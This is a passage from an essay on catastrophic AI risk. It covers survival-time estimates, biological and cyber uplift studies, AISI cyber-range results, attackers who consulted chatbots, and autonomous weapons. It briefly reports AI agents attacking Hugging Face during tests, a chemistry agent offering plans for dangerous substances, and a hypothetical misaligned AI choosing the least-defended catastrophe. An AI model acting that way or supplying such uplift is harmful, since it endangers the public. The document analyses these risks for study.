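Sotos shows that when the AI is only as dangerous as one person, the lifespan civilisation loses to it shrinks roughly with the square of the number of people, so ten times as many people means a hundredth of the loss. This happens because a civilisation with more people has less time left to lose. The risk the AI adds in the first year hardly changes, and it falls slightly only because civilisation is more likely to end that year even without the AI. Similarly, a disease that kills one patient in twenty each year, whatever their age, takes decades off the expected life of a healthy twenty-year-old but only months off that of a hundred-year-old.

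If we measure danger by lost lifespan, software that made biological attacks easier would reduce the threat from superintelligence, because it would leave less risk for a superintelligence to add. Sotos calls this consequence paradoxical.

Sotos mainly wants to know what to work on first, which can be calculated from the same figures. With 3,000 dangerous people and the 5% AI, removing all the human risk would raise the median from 12.8 years to 13.5, while removing the AI would raise it to 231. With 180,000 people, removing the human risk would raise the median from 3 years to 13.5, while removing the AI would raise it only to about 4. The human risk deserves priority over the AI only if more than about 51,000 people are as dangerous as he supposes.

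His conclusion therefore depends on human risk already being very high. He says that if 3,000 biologists gave civilisation a 99% chance of ending within 20 years, a superintelligence could add at most 1 percentage point. That is true, but each biologist would have to be about 77 times as dangerous as in his main example. On his original figures, the biologists create a risk of about 6% over 20 years, and the AI, at 5% a year, would raise it to about 66%.

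Policy writers make similar arguments about priorities without using a formula. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) says we should deal with more urgent AI harms first, especially since researchers have limited resources. This makes sense if the urgent harms are also large or if the later ones can wait, but urgency alone doesn't show either.

### When the actors aren't independent

Sotos's formula also assumes that each person decides independently. If all 3,000 biologists instead acted together or not at all, the annual risk would be one in a million, and the median survival time would be about 693,000 years. Real people are somewhere between these extremes. A war might make many of them dangerous in the same year, and the same police force might stop several of them.

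Independence is even less plausible for AI. Copies of one model run on the same software, so a flaw that makes one copy dangerous may affect them all. An AI could also change what humans do. If it doubled every biologist's annual chance of ending civilisation, the median would fall from 231 years to about 116, even if the AI took no action of its own. If it instead helped stop half of their attempts, the median would rise to 462 years. The formula counts the AI as one more dangerous individual, which leaves out both effects. The omission is odd, because Sotos argues in the rest of the paper that software will make many more humans dangerous.

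### Defending at the point of harm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share Sotos's view that people pay too much attention to intelligence. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that power is what matters, and define it as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have nearly the same brains as prehistoric people but much more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's abilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but think we can prevent those abilities from giving AI dangerous power. For example, engineers can give a program access only to what it needs for its task, and add a circuit breaker that stops the program if it passes a safety limit.

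Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to misuse. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a persuasive email to a company's employees. The AI often can't tell whether the email is ordinary marketing or an attempt to steal passwords. Refusing all such requests would make it useless to honest people, but accepting them would help thieves. They conclude that the main defences should be where the harm would happen. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training protect the company whether a human or an AI wrote the message.

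They would defend against biological attacks mainly by controlling dangerous materials and screening orders for them. They also say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already widely available online. This is a good reason to think the risk doesn't depend on AI being superior, but AI could still make it much larger by making more people capable of an attack.

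Sotos, like Narayanan and Kapoor, would limit what an attacker can do, whether the attacker is a person or a machine. But Sotos expects biological defence to lag behind attack, because a microbe can spread before a vaccine exists, and because an attacker needs only one method while defenders must prepare for all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about defence. Most of their evidence comes from computer security, where defenders can use AI to search their own systems for flaws and repair them before attackers find them.

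The Knight Institute's follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), points out that narrow superhuman ability is not new in computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used them too, and security improved. The essay admits that earlier changes in computer security were painful, and that for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping websites.

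Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will change the economy slowly, because companies take years to reorganise their work around a new technology. But they clarify in the follow-up that an attacker doesn't have to go through this process. Their case for safety therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much effort people put into defence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has two important gaps. It explicitly leaves out military AI, so it doesn't cover autonomous weapons or false nuclear warnings. They also expect that a system will have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. If a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster, for instance, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. But a system can do harm before anyone has trusted it with anything important, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did during test exercises.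 That attack was far from a catastrophe, and its discovery led OpenAI to tighten its controls.

### Whether superiority multiplies the other risks

People who worry about superintelligence can accept almost everything in the table of seven catastrophes. They can agree that a pandemic or a coup needs no superior machine, and still argue that a superior machine would make each of them more likely and more destructive:

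1. An AI with greater ability can help more people do harm, and help each of them do more of it.
2. It can also look for weaknesses in the defences that would stop a human attacker.
3. If it has harmful goals of its own, it can choose whichever catastrophe people have prepared for least.
4. So reducing the risk from superior AI would reduce many other risks too.

This argument challenges the weakest part of the case for defending at the point of harm. If AI gave ten times as many people the ability to end civilisation, but new defences stopped nine attempts in ten, Sotos's median would stay at 231 years. If the defences stopped only half the attempts, it would fall to 46 years. An AI that could reliably find ways round the defences would reduce the share of attempts they stop, and people would have to improve them continually to keep the same level of protection.

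But greater ability would help defenders too, so we can't tell from the first two steps whether the overall risk rises. The third is more worrying because it removes the human attacker, whom police might catch or deter. But it requires an AI with harmful goals and the means to pursue them, and nobody knows how likely that is. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning we don't yet know whether the true risk is above zero and more research could tell us.

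Past experience may also be a poor guide. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is a normal technology. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he agrees with them about jobs but not about safety, because AI develops abilities that even its makers don't foresee. He thinks this could justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may still be right, because if AI is abnormal, it is even more important not to slow down defence.

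Both sides can therefore support better security for hospitals and closer checks on dangerous materials. They disagree much more about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour them because they give defenders powerful tools and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. They admit that open models could make a superintelligence harder to contain, and that no compromise removes this conflict. If Sotos is right about the number of dangerous people, releasing open models could also increase that number.

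Restricting the best models might not help for long. In their follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. They think a short delay can still help if it gives defenders time to prepare, but many schools, hospitals and power grids currently lack the capacity to use it.

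## AI used for mass physical harm: biology, chemistry and cyberattack

Sotos's estimates of how long civilisation might last depended mainly on how many people can carry out a devastating attack. An AI could raise that number without being superior to anyone, by helping people who would otherwise fail. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much access to an AI system increases a person's ability to do something harmful.

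Uplift depends on what the person could have done without the AI. A chatbot hardly makes a would-be poisoner more dangerous if it tells him something he could have read in any chemistry textbook. This dependence makes uplift hard to measure. A company can test whether its model can provide dangerous information, and the police can find out whether an attacker asked for it, but neither finding shows what he would have managed alone.

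### From intent to casualties

Killing a great many people with a biological or chemical weapon takes at least five stages, and AI can help more with some than with others.

| Link in the chain | How AI might help | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Explains and combines published science | Errors that a beginner can't spot |
| Materials | Works out what a project needs | Cost, licences and suppliers' checks |
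| Skill | Suggests why an experiment failed | Lack of practice |
| Production | Plans the work, and may run automated equipment | Equipment, time and danger to the maker |
| Delivery | Helps with planning | Physical conditions, chance and the police |

Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through each of the five links, and his luck with one doesn't affect the others. His chance of getting through all five is about 1 in 3,000. If an AI raises his chance to 60% on two of the links, knowledge and skill, his overall chance becomes nine times as high, or about 1 in 350. He will still almost certainly fail. If better checks by suppliers then cut his chance of getting the materials from 20% to 2%, his overall chance falls to slightly below what it was without the AI.

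Real links aren't independent, and a determined group can try more than once. But the multiplication explains how two experts can agree about what a chatbot knows and disagree about how dangerous it is, since they may have different views of the links the chatbot doesn't affect.

Some weapons take far fewer steps to use. Someone who already owns a gun needs very little from an AI. Hacking doesn't require a laboratory, so an AI that is good with computers could do most of the work itself.

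### A trial with 153 beginners

The best public evidence about uplift in biology comes from a laboratory in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen questions and answers.

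The participants worked alone, four hours a day for eight weeks, on tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people (6.6%) with the internet alone. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the analysis of all participants.

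Too few people finished for this result to prove that AI doesn't help. With six more successes, the AI group's success rate would have been roughly double the internet group's. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

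After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Under the model, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62, so AI might have made people somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. For the core sequence as a whole, the range is 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, between about 4.5% and 15.5% could succeed with it.

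The trial therefore neither shows nor rules out uplift, though it makes a very large effect from those models unlikely. Some of its results suggest a smaller effect. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached the stage. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI successfully grew cells, compared with 63% of those without it.

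Someone planning an attack would face difficulties that the trial left out. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. On the other hand, they had only a four-hour lesson in using AI, they couldn't study at home, and they had only eight weeks, while a real attacker might have years.

### Bad advice and unpractised hands

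The trial's results surprised people partly because the same models do well on written tests. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The AI often did better alone than the beginners did with its help.

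One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. Participants in the laboratory trial seem to have felt that written instructions weren't enough, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

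However, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that some participants failed before the work required manual skill. They work for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and they reviewed the trial's records with researchers from RAND, a policy research institute. One task began with choosing the right materials from a list, which can be done on paper. The original analysis recorded that 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials. Only 12 people in that group completed the task, so most of the 56 appeared to have failed at the bench.

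The laboratory notebooks show that many people asked for both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Others had the right materials but chose the wrong method. Only 29 people started the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of them succeeded. That is a rate of 41%, about twice the rate based on the original count.

The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most serious mistakes. They also found the newer models better with vague or badly written questions, which beginners tend to ask. They reasonably expect a new trial to find more uplift. But correct advice doesn't guarantee success, and the people who had a bad plan might have failed at the lab work even with a good one. We can only guess the size of the improvement until someone repeats the trial with current models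 and real beginners.

### Where developers draw the line

The AI group had access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 throughout the trial. Anthropic released the model in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because the company couldn't rule out that it would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. The company's evidence included a small trial in which people wrote plans but didn't carry them out. Those with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

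This response is compatible with the laboratory results, because a trial can fail to detect a danger that a company still can't rule out, especially when the trial could easily have missed a doubling. A company also has good reason to add safeguards before it has proof of danger, since it can remove a filter that proves unnecessary but can't recall a weapon that someone builds while it waits.

Anthropic has since set two thresholds for this danger, CB-1 and CB-2. Roughly, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 if it could help expert teams make new kinds that might do far more damage than past disasters. The two thresholds require different evidence, because a trial with undergraduates provides some evidence about CB-1 but almost none about whether a model would be useful to a government laboratory.

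The second group may matter more than the debate about beginners suggests. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to weaponize pathogens. According to enikos.gr's Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting, some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories. Such users already have equipment and trained staff. An AI that saved them six months of work would give them real uplift, even if it were useless to a beginner.

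Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the newspaper that chatbots have so far had a relatively limited effect on the overall risk. He thinks models trained directly on genetic data could change this. In August 2026 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute announced that such models had helped them design working viruses that infect only bacteria. More than 30 countries back the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026), the report finds that AI can give laboratory instructions and help with failed experiments, but leaves open how much this adds to the real danger, because weapons remain hard to make.

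The same report contains the more alarming finding that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists this among its critical findings. It is a weak claim about danger, because most of the equipment in a biology laboratory also has potential for misuse, and the figure doesn't measure how many people could exploit it.

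### Skill, materials and screening

Sceptics argue that AI helps attackers with the steps that were already easy. Published science has been easy to find for decades, yet biological attacks have been rare and mostly small. If knowledge had been the main obstacle, the internet should have led to many more attacks. The sceptics infer that attackers lack practical skill and materials, which a chatbot can't provide. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that many scientists consider the present safeguards sufficient.

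The part of this argument about skill has weakened. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, and that biosecurity professionals may be relying too much on attackers' inexperience. The trial gives them some support, because 55% of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

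Hardly anyone finished the whole sequence, though, with or without AI. Even if a beginner can learn each part of a project, the whole can be very difficult because they have to get every part right. Past attacks may instead have been rare because few people with the ability wanted to carry one out. If so, the sceptics are right that knowledge wasn't the main obstacle, but wrong to conclude that practical skill was. Making many more people capable would then be dangerous, since a few of them might want to attack.

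Controlling materials is a better defense, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. The main example is made-to-order DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. In autumn 2026 the United States introduced new rules on these orders. Biosecurity experts gave the rules tempered praise, according to a story in the journal *Science* listed by Homeland Security News Wire.

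A screening list can contain only sequences already known to be dangerous, and AI may help people design new ones. Screening also depends on every supplier taking part, including those in countries that don't require it. RAND therefore recommends combining it with limits on who may use the most capable models, ways of detecting misuse, and deterrence. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* quotes RAND's view that no single safeguard is enough.

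Some people who work on the problem expect it to become more urgent soon. In *Artificial intelligence* (Irish Times, 2026), Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety said that he and his colleagues expected AI's abilities in biology to at some point cause the kind of alarm that Anthropic's Mythos model had caused over hacking. He mentioned a serious biological weapons incident within the next year only as a possibility, alongside another disruptive attack on a company's systems. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* points out that there is no public evidence so far of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself. Governments would try to keep any covert work secret, so we can infer little about it from the lack of public evidence.

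### Forty thousand toxic molecules

The most famous warning about chemistry came in 2022 from Fabio Urbina and colleagues at an American company that used AI to look for new medicines. Their software normally avoided toxic molecules, but for a security conference they made it search for them. In less than six hours it listed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons and new molecules.

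The researchers made none of these molecules. The software had only predicted that they were toxic, and such a molecule may be impossible to make or may fall apart in air. The experiment concerned only the knowledge link in the chain. Attackers may not need new molecules, because the chemical weapons that armies developed in the last century are already deadly enough. New molecules would matter mainly to someone trying to evade lists of banned substances.

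Later work has moved from finding molecules to planning how to make them. In 2023 Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built an AI agent that could plan ordinary chemical reactions and run them on laboratory robots. When they tested its safety with 11 dangerous or illegal substances, it offered plans for making four and refused the rest. They didn't carry out the plans, so we don't know whether any would have worked. But an agent that can operate equipment could eventually do some of the practical work that unskilled people can't, which now helps keep them from making such substances. It would then make sense for the robots' owners to check what they are making.

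The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that even a group with skill and money can fail to kill on the scale it wants. It recruited trained chemists, spent millions of dollars and built its own factory. In 1995 its members released nerve gas on three Tokyo commuter lines in the morning rush hour, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult had hoped to kill far more, and its earlier attempts with biological weapons had apparently killed nobody.

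Sceptics argue from the Aum case that a lone beginner with a chatbot has little chance, since even chemists with a factory struggled with production and delivery. Others reply that Aum made mistakes a good adviser would have caught. I think both are partly right, and that the case gives more reason to worry about groups than about individuals, because an AI that corrects mistakes is most useful to people who have already solved the expensive parts of the problem.

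### Breaking into simulated networks

Cyberattacks differ from biological and chemical attacks because testers can let an AI attempt almost the whole attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

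No model had completed it before April 2026, when AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done so in 3 of 10 attempts. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs pumps and valves. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is little evidence of whether it could have attacked the machinery.

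A newer version of the same model got further a few weeks later. In tests described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the Cooling Tower range as a seven-step attack. With only ten attempts, the model's true success rate on Cooling Tower could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. But an attacker can often try again. At a 30% success rate, he would have about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, if nobody noticed the failures.

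In a real network, somebody might well notice the intruder. Both ranges start with the attacker already inside. They have no staff watching for intruders, few of the defensive tools a careful company would use, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said in April that it therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps defend British organisations against hackers. The range simulates a company that does commercially sensitive research, and it has stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

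The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours for a test that had taken five months to design, build and secure. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a successful run typically cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The price may matter as much as the success rate, because a criminal who could afford one human expert for a week could afford many runs.

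This result also calls for caution, because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards and no human defenders were present. Mathur reports that a mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no passwords. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that he also noted the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The absence of defenders in the test is little reassurance for a hospital that runs old software and has no security staff at night.

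Results are more mixed when models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

Attackers have started to use such tools outside the laboratory. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. In November an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, though benefit payments continued. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The NCSC found that the attacks it had studied exploited familiar weaknesses and did nothing that an ordinary attacker couldn't do. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper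 and more persistent, and this uplift without superiority may be the most common kind.

### How often cyberattacks kill

Breaking into a network doesn't usually hurt anyone physically. To cause deaths at a factory or a power station, an attacker has to reach the control system, understand the process well enough to make it dangerous, and get past safety devices, some of which are mechanical and aren't connected to a computer. Operators may also notice and shut the plant down by hand. The Cooling Tower simulation tests part of this sequence, but it can't show whether a real valve would have burst.

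Governments have used cyberattacks to do physical damage. The Stuxnet program, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. In December 2015 hackers cut off the electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. Neither attack is known to have killed anyone, and no death from hackers taking over industrial machinery has been publicly confirmed.

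Most of the known deaths linked to cyberattacks are of hospital patients. Criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom, and patients then wait longer for treatment. In 2024, criminals attacked a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and King's College Hospital later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. It can be hard to show that an attack contributed to a death. In 2020, German prosecutors investigated the death of a woman whose ambulance had to bypass a hospital in Düsseldorf because of an attack, and concluded that she would probably have died anyway.

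Statistics can reveal deaths that investigating a single patient would not. Hannah Neprash and colleagues at the University of Minnesota compared death rates in American hospitals before and during cyberattacks. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021, or about 7 to 11 a year. If cheap AI led to ten times as many attacks of the same kind, they would kill around 70 to 110 Medicare patients a year. This would be a serious harm, but the deaths would accumulate gradually across separate hospitals.

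A catastrophe would need something worse, such as many hospitals losing their systems in the same week, or a long power cut in winter. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransom attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028, but its forecast doesn't cover how many people such attacks would kill. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) explains that the energy sector still relies on old equipment that its makers never meant to connect to the internet. AI can also help defenders find weaknesses in this equipment, but they may still be unable to repair a flaw in a thirty-year-old control system.

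### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

Some people have already used chatbots while preparing to kill. On 1 January 2025 a soldier shot himself and blew up a rented Tesla outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, causing minor injuries to seven people. The Decoder's *ChatGPT helped plan Tesla cybertruck attack, police say* reports that the police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning, and that the sheriff called this a "game changer". OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him only public information. Futurism's *Cybertruck Bomber Used ChatGPT to Plan His Attack* notes that it was unclear whether ChatGPT had given him any illegal information. He may have needed little help, since he was a trained soldier.

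The records are much fuller for a shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, which killed two people and injured six. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on a year of chat logs from the student accused of the attack, who has pleaded not guilty. That morning he asked ChatGPT about guns, earlier mass shootings, and when the student union was busiest. The attack began a few minutes after his last question.

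These answers probably didn't change much, because any student could guess that the building fills up at lunchtime. The Western Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave factual answers anyone could find on the internet and didn't encourage him. A victim's widow alleges in the lawsuit that it fed his delusions. He had sent it more than 6,600 messages over the year, and it had sometimes urged him to call a crisis line. If the chatbot made a difference, it may have done so by affecting his state of mind, and a test of dangerous knowledge wouldn't measure that effect.

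The case for practical uplift looks stronger in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people there, six of them at a school. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered the killer's questions about building and using firearms over about eight months, and helped diagnose faults. A search engine doesn't give this kind of sustained advice. But the attack might have succeeded without it, since many people have carried out similar attacks without AI.

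HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* (2026) reports that the British public inquiry into the 2024 murder of three girls in Southport reviewed a list of more than 30 attacks or plots involving AI, with over 70 deaths. The list includes a stabbing at a Finnish school in May 2025 and an explosion in Delhi that November. HeadTopics is a news aggregator and gets the month of the Tumbler Ridge shooting wrong, so its details need checking. The death total counts everyone who died in an attack whose perpetrator had allegedly used AI, including people who might have been killed anyway.

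Organised groups may gain more from AI than lone attackers do, because an armed group that already has materials and people willing to use them faces fewer remaining obstacles to an attack. According to the Irish Times, University of Cambridge research published in July 2026 found that Boko Haram militants had used several companies' chatbots for propaganda, combat operations and designing explosive devices.

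None of these cases comes close to a catastrophe in the sense used here. The attackers used guns, knives and explosives, all of which predate chatbots. But the cases do show that people who intend to kill turn to AI for help, and that it sometimes helps them. The Southport Inquiry also heard about a test by the research group Tech Against Terrorism, in which ChatGPT refused only 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80% for other models.

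Conversations with a chatbot can also reveal an attacker. In June 2025, eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI closed the killer's account because of conversations about gun violence. Some employees wanted to tell the police, but the company decided that the case didn't meet its standard of credible and imminent planning. The killer opened a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the attack. In the third quarter of 2026, the company referred more than 200 cases to the police. Companies can report only the conversations they can see, and they can't see those of someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

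## Autonomous weapons and automated warning systems

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks a target without anyone giving the final order, whereas a person who gets advice from a chatbot still has to do the killing. The weapon doesn't have to be superior to anyone to do this, and the simplest ones have little or no intelligence.

### Choosing a target and steering towards it

The US Department of Defense, which revised its policy in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly describes a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After someone switches it on, it attacks when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", such as the shape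 of a tank. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

The ICRC's definition is somewhat wider, since it includes landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, while the American policy excludes mines. The American definition also depends on who counts as an operator. The 2012 policy used the term "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new policy dropped "human", though it still defines an operator as a person. Without that definition, an army could let one AI pick targets for another and say that an operator had chosen them.

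If a pilot fires a missile at a particular ship and the missile steers itself there, the weapon is only semi-autonomous. If he tells it to sink any warship it finds in a bay, it is autonomous, even if the engine and sensors are the same. Real weapons can be harder to classify. Just Security points out that a semi-autonomous weapon may also attack a "specific target group" selected by an operator, and that it is unclear how the Pentagon interprets that phrase.

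An autonomous weapon needs a sensor, a way of recognising targets, and a munition, but not general intelligence. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an American air-defence network of the late 1950s that used radar signals to track aircraft and showed its operators which defences could reach them. Later American systems carried out every stage of an attack automatically.

Reliable recognition is harder than it sounds. Suppose a drone searches a road for military lorries, recognising 95% of them and mistaking only 1% of civilian lorries for military ones. If 20 military and 1,000 civilian lorries use the road, the drone will pick out 19 military lorries and 10 civilian ones, so about a third of its targets will be civilian. Better recognition would help, as would keeping the drone away from busy roads, but the ability to write essays would not.

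### What armies have used

Some weapons have chosen their own targets for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from around 1990, flies over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives into the transmitter. Many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a human gunner would be too slow.

Most of the AI in Ukraine's small attack drones works only in the last stage of an attack. A pilot still chooses the target on a screen, and the software then tracks it and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

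There is much less evidence of drones choosing their own targets. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone against retreating soldiers in 2020. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it didn't establish that they had chosen their own targets in this case. The manufacturer said the drone can't attack unless an operator presses a button. In 2023 a Ukrainian company told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out a few attacks without human oversight, but this claim is hard to check.

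Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, mentions concern about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. But as A News notes, public information often doesn't show how far humans were involved in a particular attack. A drone may have both manual and autonomous modes, and its wreckage may not show which one the operator used.

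### Ten thousand drones

Stuart Russell, who described the gorilla problem, has warned for years that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A remotely flown drone needs a pilot, so an army can attack only as fast as its pilots can work.
2. An autonomous drone doesn't need one, so one person can launch as many as he can get.
3. Small drones are cheap and getting cheaper.
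4. No soldier has to agree to each killing.
5. So a small group could kill thousands of people, and could choose which people.

Suppose somebody has 10,000 drones and 100 pilots, who can each fly three attacks an hour. The pilots would need about 33 hours to use all the drones, and the victims could spend most of that time hiding. Autonomous drones could all attack in the same hour. If one in ten killed somebody, 1,000 people would die. At $500 each, the drones would have cost $5 million.

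One objection is that countermeasures work. On the night of 6 September 2025, Russia launched about 800 drones at Ukraine. The Ukrainian air force said it had stopped more than 700, and early reports put the death toll at about four. This is strong evidence that a large number of drones doesn't automatically cause mass death. But most of these drones were flying to fixed locations, while the argument concerns drones that look for people, and few cities at peace have defences comparable to Ukraine's.

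Supply is a bigger problem for a small group. Ten thousand explosive charges are much harder to buy than ten thousand drones, and the group would have to arm, store and transport the drones without the police noticing. Small drones also can't fly far. According to A News, the UN human rights office has nevertheless warned that such weapons could become increasingly easy for armed groups and criminals to get unless states prohibit them.

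States can get the explosives, but many could already kill thousands of people with artillery. The fourth step matters most for a government that wants to massacre its own citizens, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and the crowd has no air defences. So the argument is more convincing about governments than about terrorists, at least for now.

An army could also cause a massacre by mistake. If one soldier misidentifies a school bus, the soldier beside him may notice, but ten thousand drones running the same software would probably all make the same mistake.

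### The alarm of September 1983

A machine can also endanger people without carrying a weapon. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

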